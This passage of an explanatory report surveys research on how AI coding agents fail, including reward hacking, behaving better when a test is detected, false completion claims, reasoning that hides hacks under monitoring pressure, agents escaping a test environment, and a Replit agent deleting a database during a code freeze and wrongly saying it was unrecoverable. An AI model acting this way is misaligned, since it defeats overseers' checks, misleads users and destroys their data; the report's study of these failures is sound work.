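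The same post gives a more serious reason to doubt low scores. In one environment designed to tempt the agent, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a low rate in testing may underestimate how often it takes shortcuts in ordinary use. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the large drop comes from a single environment.

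Security tasks have produced some of the worst results. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found cheating by all five models it tested, and that most would not admit it when asked. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security evaluation.

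### Agents that fit the examples

An agent can also miss the goal when the tests are correct but cover only part of it. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, each for one recurring job such as translating scientific PDFs. The coding agent starts with an empty folder in ten tasks, adds features to an existing agent in another ten, and tries to raise a working agent's benchmark score in the remaining five.

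For the first 20 tasks, the coding agent gets a written requirement and two example cases. It can submit its work repeatedly and see its scores on those examples. Six hidden cases then test the finished product, including on parts of the requirement that the examples don't cover. A language model grades each result against a rubric, and a product that won't start or produces no usable output gets zero.

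Among the five models tested, the best average score was 19.1 out of 100 for new agents and 31.6 for added features. Eleven of the 50 new agents scored at least 90 on their example cases but averaged only 9.9 on the hidden cases. In one of them, the coding agent had written the two examples directly into the program.

Overfitting explains only part of that drop. The hidden cases deliberately test more of the requirement, so a coding agent that overlooked one sentence of it would also do worse on them. The five benchmark tasks give a cleaner comparison because their visible and hidden cases come from the same collection. On those tasks, the average gain was 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on hidden ones.

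Part of the difference arises because the researchers kept whichever submission scored highest on the visible cases. But the code itself showed overfitting in 14 of the 25 runs. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote instructions for the visible types of task and used keywords to choose among them. The agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones.

Many of the new agents had code that looked complete but did not work. Of 270 attempts to run them on hidden cases, 157 failed a basic check, mostly because the program crashed or timed out. Reading the code did not reveal these failures. With the weakest model excluded, the judge's code scores averaged 44.2 for agents that later got zero and 45.8 for the others. One agent with added features passed every basic check but left four of its five required kinds of output empty, then reported that it had finished.

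The coding agents' own reports were also unreliable. Wang and colleagues compared 61 final reports with records of the work and found nine false claims of completion. They found no contradictions in reports where the agent admitted partial failure, so admissions of failure were more reliable than claims of success.

Other studies have found similar claims. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on reviewing sets of files. In two thirds of the runs, the agent did not open every file, and in about four fifths of those runs it did not say so. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in the runs with these misleading reports as in runs where they covered every file. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600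 real coding sessions, or around 170 sessions. This rate is probably lower because the work was easier and the definition stricter.

AgentSWE didn't train any of the models, so it can't show what caused these habits, but it shows that an agent can overfit within a single job if it keeps revising its work against the same two examples. The results also vary widely. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three builds of the same feature, so small differences between models mean little.

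### Training on the written reasoning

A developer who finds reward hacking may try to penalise it by checking the reasoning that models often write out before they act, which sometimes mentions the shortcut. The wording of that reasoning is also a proxy for what the model does, so a model can learn to change the wording and still take the shortcut.

Google reported evidence of this in October 2026, in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The relevant passage, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any model that Google released.

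During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks in which the model did not mention the shortcut rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If those features are a fair measure of the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who relied on the reasoning to find hacks would then have seen the count fall from about 89 to 80, even though the total rose.

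In a comparable Google run, the grader couldn't see the reasoning, and the frequency of hacking-related words stayed roughly constant. This suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a bigger model, though.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Clearer instructions reduce cheating, but by very different amounts. The table compares instructions and one change to the task itself.

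| Source | Models and tasks | Change | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, conflicting puzzles | Strictest instructions | 92% | 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | Strict instructions | 66% | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1, conflicting SWE-bench | Strict instructions | 55% | 50% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | Option to stop and ask for a human | 54% | 9% |
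| Zhong and colleagues | o3, conflicting SWE-bench | Option to stop and ask for a human | 49% | 12% |
| Kouremetis | 22 models, security puzzles | Strictest instructions | 33.0% | 8.5% |
| *Section 4a* | Claude Mythos Preview, impossible coding problems | Instruction against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |

The loosest instructions in ImpossibleBench told the agent to follow the request and pass all the tests, but it couldn't do both. The strictest told it to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. Some of the improvement therefore came from removing a contradiction in the instructions. But when the researchers removed only the demand to pass all the tests, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time on the puzzles.

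The option to stop worked well for OpenAI's models but much less well for Claude Opus 4.1. It gives the agent an acceptable way to end a job it can't finish honestly, whereas ordinary test scores don't reward stopping. In Kouremetis's study, the harshest warnings increased cheating in four of the models, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test system.

Restricting access to the tests is more dependable than asking an agent to leave them alone. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks because they could not use the tests to find mistakes. Read-only access restored the ordinary scores, but agents could still write special cases to pass the tests. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised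 the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

Held-out checks, which never count towards the reward, can expose shortcuts but don't prevent them. In the invented example where the shortcut is easier, the pass rate would be 98.5% on the training tests but 10% on held-out checks that only real solutions pass. The developer should then fix the tests or stop training. If the developer instead tries hundreds of versions and keeps whichever does best on the held-out checks, those checks become a target too.

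More examples helped only up to a point in AgentSWE. On two tasks, providing two example cases instead of none raised the average scores by 34.3 and 29.3 points. With four examples, the first score stayed about the same and the second fell from 33.5 to 15.2. Telling the coding agent to write its own cases and run the whole program raised one average from 39.2 to 48.9, but with only three builds per condition, the increase could be due to chance.

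Developers can also change the training itself. Anthropic has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but warns that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. Automated monitors that look for hacks can help at first, then lose their value as the model learns to hack in ways they don't catch. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to avoid this by not penalising the hacks. When a monitor detects a hack, the method stores what the model learns from it in a separate set of weights, which the researchers delete after training. In their experiments, this could also remove hacks that the monitor had missed, and the models still learned the intended task. However, they tested only small models and simple monitors.

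## Oversight by people who cannot judge the code

The shop owner can't hide tests from an agent or search its code for special cases, because both require understanding programs. A weak chess player with a strong adviser has a similar problem. The player often can't tell whether a suggested move is good, and the adviser's reasons may involve positions the player would never have considered. But when the game ends in checkmate, the player knows who won as surely as a grandmaster does.

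### Chess advice from liars

In 2023, users of the forum LessWrong tested what happens when most of a chess player's advisers are lying. LordWilmgaddark explained in *Deception chess*, a post looking for players, that the idea came from AI research, where someone working with a possibly malicious AI would also have to tell good advice from bad.

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reported the first game. Alex, whose rating was very roughly 800 to 900, played a chess program that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. Three stronger players, rated up to about 1600, advised Alex in a group chat. Two of them wanted Alex to lose, and Alex knew this but did not know which two.

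Alex won. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below the opponent has an expected score of 0.09, so the advice probably helped, although one game with such rough ratings can't show how much. After the game, Alex was 70% confident that the honest adviser was someone who had in fact been lying.

The liar had earned some of that trust by accident. At move 21, the honest adviser recommended an active queen move. The liar made up a warning that the queen might get trapped, and Alex chose a quieter move. An engine later showed that the danger was real, so the lie had saved Alex from a blunder that might have lost the game. Near the end, the honest adviser suggested a pawn move that led to a simple winning position, but Alex turned it down because it looked like a sacrifice.

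Alex had concentrated more on judging the moves than on working out who was honest. Alex found this much easier than coming up with good moves alone, and played safe when the advisers disagreed. This is encouraging for clients, who also have to judge work they couldn't have produced. But the same liar had planned to give good advice first and betray Alex later, and the program played so badly that the game ended before the betrayal.

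The second game had a larger gap in skill. The player was new to chess, and the advisers had Chess.com ratings of about 1900. At move 22, a liar suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder, but the player was short of time and took the rook, which lost the queen and soon the game. The honest adviser had also struggled to justify good moves, because the player couldn't follow concrete lines more than a move or two deep, while the liars could answer with general principles.

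Zane stopped after these two games. One win and one loss, with different players and opponents, can't establish how much the gap in skill matters.

Outside such an experiment, a weak player could just use Stockfish, which isn't designed to mislead. Clients have no equally trustworthy program for checking a booking site. Even in chess, an engine can't settle every question about a game. *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals* describes a test by David Smerdon in which more than 4,000 people looked at seven games and judged whether one of the players had cheated. They could use engines to analyse the moves, but on average they did no better than chance, though stronger players did somewhat better.

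### What a client can see

The owner can make a booking, cancel it and see whether the refund arrives. Each check is as solid as seeing a checkmate, but it covers only the case the owner tried. Suppose the site mishandles one booking in 500. An owner who tries 20 typical bookings has about a 4% chance of seeing the fault. If the fault affects only appointments on the night the clocks change, the owner won't see it unless they think to test a booking for that night.

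The owner has even more trouble seeing how hard the code will be to change later. As with the two versions of the jsonschema warning, the owner notices nothing until months later, when a small requested change is slow to make or breaks something else.

Security faults are a special case because attackers look for them. If customers can read one another's bookings by changing a number in the web address, the site still looks normal to everyone who opens only their own. An ordinary rare fault might affect a handful of customers a year, but an attacker who finds this fault can copy every booking in an afternoon.

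The founder of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, said publicly that AI had written all of its code. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports that its researchers browsed the site as ordinary users would and, within minutes, found a key in the code sent to every visitor's browser. The key let anyone read and change the whole database, which held around 1.5 million bot passwords and tens of thousands of email addresses, according to Fortune (2026). The founder could have used the site for weeks without noticing the problem, because the key did not affect what appeared on the screen.

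### Security that nobody asked for

In vibe coding, people describe what they want in ordinary language and accept the code with little or no reading. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SusVibes to measure how secure the resulting code is. They looked for open-source features that a human programmer had first written insecurely and later fixed. They removed each feature from the code, had a language model write a request describing only what the feature should do, and gave that request to coding agents. One set of tests checks whether the new version works, and another checks whether it has the original security fault.

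SusVibes has 186 tasks. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working solutions, solving 57.0% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure. About four in five of its working solutions therefore had a security fault.

One task was to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Checking a password takes a little time, so for an account without a usable password, the secure version does a fake check that takes just as long. The agent's version answered immediately. An attacker can measure this difference in response times to work out which usernames exist, then target those people. In a demonstration, both versions would reject the login with the same message.

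Newer agents have improved much more at making features work than at making them secure. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends SusVibes to 200 tasks. The table compares some of its results with the original SusVibes results and with results from a different 48-task benchmark in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026).

| Agent and model | Tasks | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
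|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | SusVibes | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | Extended SusVibes | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | Extended SusVibes | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5.5 | 48 other tasks | 94.2% | 86.7% | 92% |

The two models tested with Cursor scored the same for working code, but one produced secure solutions more than twice as often. A client who tried out the features would have had no reason to prefer either. In a later version of the leaderboard, summarised by the software company Uvik, the best secure score is 29.0%, for Cursor with Claude Fable 5.

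The results in the last row of the table are far better, but it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the newer model and how much from the tasks. SusVibes includes only features that a human programmer once got wrong, so its rates are probably much worse than those for ordinary features. It also can't show that agents write less secure code than people do, because the original human versions of these features would all have failed the security tests.

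Deployed applications give a better idea of what non-experts end up with. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected open-source projects in which AI had made at least 90% of the changes and written at least 90% of the lines. They examined a random sample of 200 web applications running on the public internet. They confirmed at least one vulnerability in 91% of them, and the average was about six. They rated two thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical. One healthcare provider's application exposed a large amount of customer information. However, the study had no comparison group of human-written applications, and companies with paid security staff may rarely publish their code.

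People who rely on these tools may also overestimate how secure their code is. In a 2022 study by Perry and colleagues, summarised in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one but were more likely to believe it was secure. The assistants of 2022 were far weaker than current agents, so the difference in security may no longer hold.

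### Experts misjudge their own speed

Experienced programmers can also be wrong about what AI does for them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial at METR with 16 programmers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial estimated

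change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. After the trial they thought AI had saved them 20%, but the measured time was 19% longer. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes with it and later believed they had needed 80, when they had needed 119. Experts in economics predicted 61 minutes, and experts in machine learning predicted 62.

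The programmers' overall impression contradicted the times they had recorded for each task. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, and even at the low end their impression was off by 22 percentage points. METR (2025) considered the misjudgement a more robust finding than the slowdown, which might not apply to later models or other kinds of work. The trial measured speed, not code quality, but it is a reason to doubt anyone's general feeling that work with an agent is going well.

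METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimated change in task time of −18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both estimates suggest that AI was now saving time, but neither rules out a slowdown.

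METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because programmers kept the work best suited to AI out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some refused to take part, and the pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others let an agent run while they did something else, which made their hours hard to count. METR therefore calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up. The trial also can't show whether the programmers who now report very large gains are right.

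In May 2026, METR (2026) asked people in a survey how much AI had increased the value of their work. On average, they estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier misjudgement. A newer experiment avoids self-assessment by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6. This 1.8-fold speed-up is relative to working with an older model, not to working without AI.

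### How much review takes place

Many open-source projects have people who could judge an agent's code, but the public record often shows no sign that they did. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,707 pull requests by agents on GitHub. Maintainers merged 28.3% of them within a minute, which is too quick to read more than a few lines. About 98% of these instant merges involved OpenAI's Codex. Maintainers merged 42.9% of Codex's pull requests within a minute, compared with 1.0% of Devin's and 0.1% of GitHub Copilot's. Codex users may have read the code before they opened the pull request, so the overall figure reflects how people use Codex more than how they review code in general.

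*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) used data from the same collection. The account that submitted the change also merged it in 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones. A person may still have checked the code, but these changes had no independent approval.

Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index still in development, found that 44.3% of 230 merged agent pull requests had no human reviewer. The pull requests were merged in May and June 2026, in projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least 10 stars on GitHub. The margin of error is about six points either way, and GitHub doesn't record whether somebody read the code without leaving a review.

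Review takes time, which may be one reason people skip it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a survey of the research, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As they used more AI, their individual output rose, but review time grew several times faster.

When maintainers do respond to an agent's work, the outcome depends partly on what they ask for. A failing test gives the agent something definite to fix, but "this feels too complicated" doesn't. Dao and colleagues found small, harmless-looking pull requests that stalled after vague comments like that. They counted a pull request as abandoned if a person had commented, the project rejected it, and nobody updated the code for more than 14 days. This happened in 3.8% of cases overall and 10% for Codex. Agents that stated a plan at the start abandoned fewer pull requests.

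Those rates are low, and an agent usually resumes work only when somebody tells it to, so the person using it may have been the one who gave up. But Yoshioka and colleagues found a related pattern, in which each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of merging for human pull requests and 2.8% lower odds for agents' pull requests. This may be partly because reviewers write more comments when an agent's code is worse to begin with.

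### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025, an AI agent made by Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who was using it to build a business application. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* describes Lemkin as a venture capital investor who had spent 100 hours vibe coding. Fortune (2025) calls him a software engineer, although he is better known as the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Most public information about the incident comes from his own posts.

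Before the deletion, the agent had already invented data, produced false reports, and misstated its test results, according to the AI Incident Database. Lemkin wrote that he had told it 11 times, in capital letters, not to do something, and it did it anyway. He also declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change. During the freeze, the agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

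Lemkin asked whether the data could be recovered and was told that all versions of the database were gone, according to Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says*. This was false, and restoring an earlier version worked. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described the restore feature as covering database changes.

The order to change nothing failed because it was only text. Lemkin found no way to enforce a freeze on the platform, and the agent kept the access it needed to delete the data. Better wording would hardly have helped, because the order already left little room for interpretation. An owner who can't read code can still ask whether an agent has access to the live customer records, and can keep a copy of them out of its reach.

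To verify the agent's test results, Lemkin would have needed to run the tests and understand them, but he could have checked its claim that the data was lost for good just by reading the documentation or pressing the restore button. He seems to have believed that claim even though it was the easiest to check, perhaps because it sounded as technical as the rest.

### Help for clients who can't read code

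A second model can review the code, and such reviewers are already quite good at finding known kinds of faults. In November 2026, the best model scored 80.4% on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find and repair security bugs. But if a booking site has six vulnerabilities, like the average application in the study of deployed sites, and a reviewer has an independent 80% chance of catching each one, the chance that it finds all six is only 26%.

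Model reviewers also raise false alarms, which a client can't recognise. Deng, Fan and Meng had four combinations of agents and instructions audit each application, which produced 2,125 possible vulnerabilities, not counting duplicates. Another agent then tried to show that each one was exploitable, for example by sending a harmless request to the live site. It succeeded for 1,287, and human experts confirmed 1,186 of those. The confirmed vulnerabilities made up 56% of the original list and 92% of the shorter one. A client who uses a model reviewer should therefore ask it to demonstrate each fault. Demonstrations don't reveal faults that every reviewer missed, and models from different companies may miss the same ones, much as model judges can share a bias.

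Asking the agent to explain its choices takes almost no effort, but it can mislead a client who judges only whether the explanation sounds reasonable. In the first chess game, an invented danger persuaded Alex, but an honest recommendation didn't. An explanation is more useful if it includes a prediction the client can test. For example, the owner can check "If you cancel the test booking now, the customer will get no refund" in a minute, whereas "Late cancellations are handled safely" is too vague to test.

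Demonstrations work best for behaviour the client cares about and can recognise. They can also reveal some security faults if the client tries things that should fail. Broken access control, where people can see or change what they shouldn't, was among the most common faults in the deployed applications. To check for it, the owner could create two customer accounts, copy the address of the first customer's booking, and try to open it from the second account. The owner would still miss the flaw in Django's password check, and an attacker may know hundreds of tricks the owner has never heard of.

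Acceptance tests are examples of correct behaviour that client and developer agree on before the work is accepted. The owner might write, "Ana cancels at 3 p.m. on Monday for 10 a.m. on Tuesday and gets no refund", and the agent turns this into an automatic test. SWE-Clar indirectly supports this approach, since its agents passed many more tasks when they had the complete requirements. But the owner can list only cases that come to mind, and an agent may fit its program to the examples, as some agents did in AgentSWE.

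A client can also add standard security requirements someone else has written. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had Claude Code and Codex build 100 web applications, each with and without the same paragraph of security requirements. With both agents, adding the paragraph led automatic scanners to report about a third fewer problems. It also roughly doubled the number of outside software packages the applications relied on, and each package can have its own faults. The agents often added login systems to applications that had no users. The scanners' reports include false alarms, so the reduction in real vulnerabilities could be larger or smaller.

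Extra requirements can also stop the program from working. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote the server side of web applications, which were then tested with automated attacks. Among the working programs, 86% of those written with security requirements withstood the attacks, compared with 65% of those written without. But only 18 of 28 attempts with the requirements both worked and withstood the attacks, compared with 17 of 28 without. These figures imply that 21 programs worked with the requirements and 26 without. A client would at least notice a program that doesn't work, and could send it back.

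The owner also has to trust that the agent's test matches the sentence about Ana. One way to check is to have the agent change the refund rule on a spare copy of the site, so that Ana does get her money back, and run the test again. If the test still passes, it isn't testing the rule. The owner should press the button and look at the result themselves, because an agent that would misreport the first test could also misreport this one.

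## How reliable the delivered software is

If the test with Ana goes well, the owner knows the refund rule worked once. The shop needs it to work for every customer, and to keep working after later changes. Most benchmark scores are averages, which can be high even when an agent rarely gets everything right.

Suppose an agent gets 90% of jobs right, and the owner asks for ten changes to the booking site. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. For a 95% chance of ten correct changes, the agent would have to get about 99.5% of jobs right.

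An agent with a 90% average success rate might have a 90% chance of completing each task, or it might always complete nine tasks out of ten and always fail the tenth. In the first case, it has a 35% chance of completing a given task ten times in a row, while in the second it does so for 90% of tasks. Researchers therefore run each task k times and report pass^k, the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds every time, alongside pass@1, its average success rate on a single attempt.

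*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured both on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or processing a refund. A simulated customer supplies details when the agent asks for them, and a program then checks what the agent did to the company's records. Each model attempted every task 20 times from the same starting point. The table also includes an older model reported in Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, which describes the same benchmark.

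| Model | Average success (pass@1) | Success on all 20 attempts (pass^20) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 25.25% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% |

Opus 5 completed nearly half of the tasks on all 20 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 66.5% chance of success, it would have done so on only about one task in 3,500, so its failures must cluster in particular tasks. GPT-5.4 had almost the same average success rate but passed far fewer tasks, 128, on every attempt. It never passed 45 tasks, which means that it passed about 61% of its attempts at the remaining 334.

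A customer may not notice a failure straight away. In an example from Microsoft, an agent tells a hotel guest it has added a request for a quiet room, but the booking record hasn't changed, and the guest doesn't find out until check-in.

These agents handle each request themselves. A program written by an agent normally does the same thing for the same input, so a refund rule that works for Ana will keep working for identical cancellations until somebody changes the code. That is a good reason to have the agent write a refund program instead of processing refunds itself. But customers will also do things that nobody tested before the release.

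### Lost games and wrong payments

Developers of chess engines can rely heavily on averages because a single game counts for so little. One weak move may lose a game, but that lowers the score by at most one point. If AlphaZero had lost one of the 72 games it drew against Stockfish, its score would have fallen from 64 out of 100 to 63.5.

The harm from a payment fault has no such limit. Suppose one version of the booking site rejects one payment in 100, and the customer has to try again. Another version handles 9,999 payments out of 10,000 correctly, but on the remaining one it charges all 2,000 past customers $50 each. The second version has the better pass rate, 99.99% against 99%. But over 10,000 payments, the first version annoys about 100 customers, while the second wrongly takes $100,000.

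### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Even a clear goal doesn't prevent rare, severe failures. KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, learns by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. These programs don't play Go well, but they lead KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help, and the attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

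In the main attack, KataGo's stones form a ring around some of the attacker's stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo badly misjudges how safe such a ring is, although a person can easily explain the danger to a novice. The attacking program found this weakness by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The new versions defended well against the original attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others. One of the others alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The table gives results for the original program and for these two kinds of extra training. "Search" is the number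 of simulated lines KataGo examined per move, and 64 is enough for superhuman play.

| KataGo version | Attack | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more of this training | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more of this training | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
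| May 2024, more of this training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds against attackers | Ninth attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds against attackers | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

More search usually helps KataGo, so rows with different amounts of search aren't directly comparable. For instance, the attack without a ring became much less effective when KataGo searched more. But even with 65,536 simulated lines per move, KataGo lost a large share of its games to opponents that a decent amateur could beat.

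In each of the nine rounds of defence, KataGo learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker. A new attacker then found another version of the ring, using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defence. Anyone who had tested KataGo only against known attacks would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type behind most language models. This version lost to ring attacks too, so the old type of network can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from the training method, because a program that trains against copies of itself rarely meets a strategy it wouldn't play. Fishtest's matches between versions of Stockfish could miss a weakness for the same reason.

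People who use KataGo to study their own games may never encounter a ring attack. A public booking site is more exposed to attacks, because anyone can send it unusual input and some people profit from doing so. A better specification could not have prevented KataGo's losses to ring attacks, because the rules of Go already define clearly who wins.

### The same programming task five times

Programming agents are also less consistent than their average scores suggest. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, running each one five times on each of 100 programming tasks. The researchers work at Toptal, which matches clients with freelancers, and engineers from its network wrote the tasks for projects they knew well. The median request is 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines.

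An inconsistent grader could make a consistent agent look unreliable, so the researchers checked the graders first. Each grader had to give full marks to the reference solution and zero to both the original code and a change that only added comments. For 35 tasks, the grader also had to accept a different but valid solution. For 30, it had to reject an adversarial one, such as a patch that edits the tests or recognises the graded inputs. For 42, it had to give a low score to a lazy attempt. More than half the tasks have none of these three additional checks, and the researchers still plan an independent audit of the graders.

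On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit on all five runs. The table shows the four models with the highest average scores.

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
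| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |

Opus 5.5 completely solved more tasks at least once, but Astra repeated its successes more consistently. Of the tasks each model completely solved at least once, Astra solved 42% on every run and Opus 5.5 solved 19%. A programmer who can run an agent several times and recognise the best result may prefer Opus 5.5. Astra's consistency matters more to the shop owner, who can't judge the code.

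Running the same agent again doesn't help if it always makes the same mistake. On a task about cancelling queued jobs, Opus 5.5 scored zero all five times, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose overall score was about half as high, averaged 75.6%. In a case like this, trying a different model is more useful than running the first one again.

The figure of 80 tasks makes agents look less reliable than they would be on ordinary work. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that current models found hard, and a run loses full credit if it misses even a minor criterion. On the other hand, they excluded and reran attempts that reached a limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5, though a client would have counted these as failures.

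*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports far better results on another benchmark. Leading systems now solve almost every task in a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, in which 480 of the 731 public tasks were repaired or retired. Contamination may have raised those scores. Even so, the contrast with ExpertCrowd-SWE suggests that reliability depends heavily on the kind of task, and that a client can't assume one benchmark's success rate will apply to their own project.

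### A workday without a forbidden action

In ORGWorld, the benchmark of simulated workdays, one missed duty or forbidden action can cancel out a day of good work. Wong gives the agent nine hours, a company handbook and nine business systems, and a program checks the results, including whether the agent met its deadlines.

Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 workdays, a success rate of 69.6%, and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31. With so few workdays, Fable 5.2's rate has a standard error of about six percentage points. If Fable 5.2 had an independent 69.6% chance of solving each workday, it would complete a five-day week without a failure only about 16% of the time.

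A day with one late report counts as unsolved, just like a day with an unauthorised payment, so this result doesn't mean that 30% of the agent's work was bad. Strict scoring suits an employer who wants to leave the agent unsupervised. If someone checks the work every evening, the employer also needs to know which mistakes that person could still correct.

### Code that agents extend again and again

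An agent can deliver a working feature and still make the next one harder to add. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 36 programming problems that grow over a total of 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add other programming languages, more flexible search patterns and automatic corrections. At each stage, the agent gets the new requirements and its previous code, but not the earlier conversation. If it built the first version around Python alone, it may have to rewrite much of the program.

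The researchers measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in overly complicated functions. They calculate it as follows:

mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Complexity here means the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with each "if" or loop. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 160 and each small one has a mass of 16, so erosion is 160/320, or 0.5.

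Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. For comparison, the researchers examined 473 open-source Python projects.

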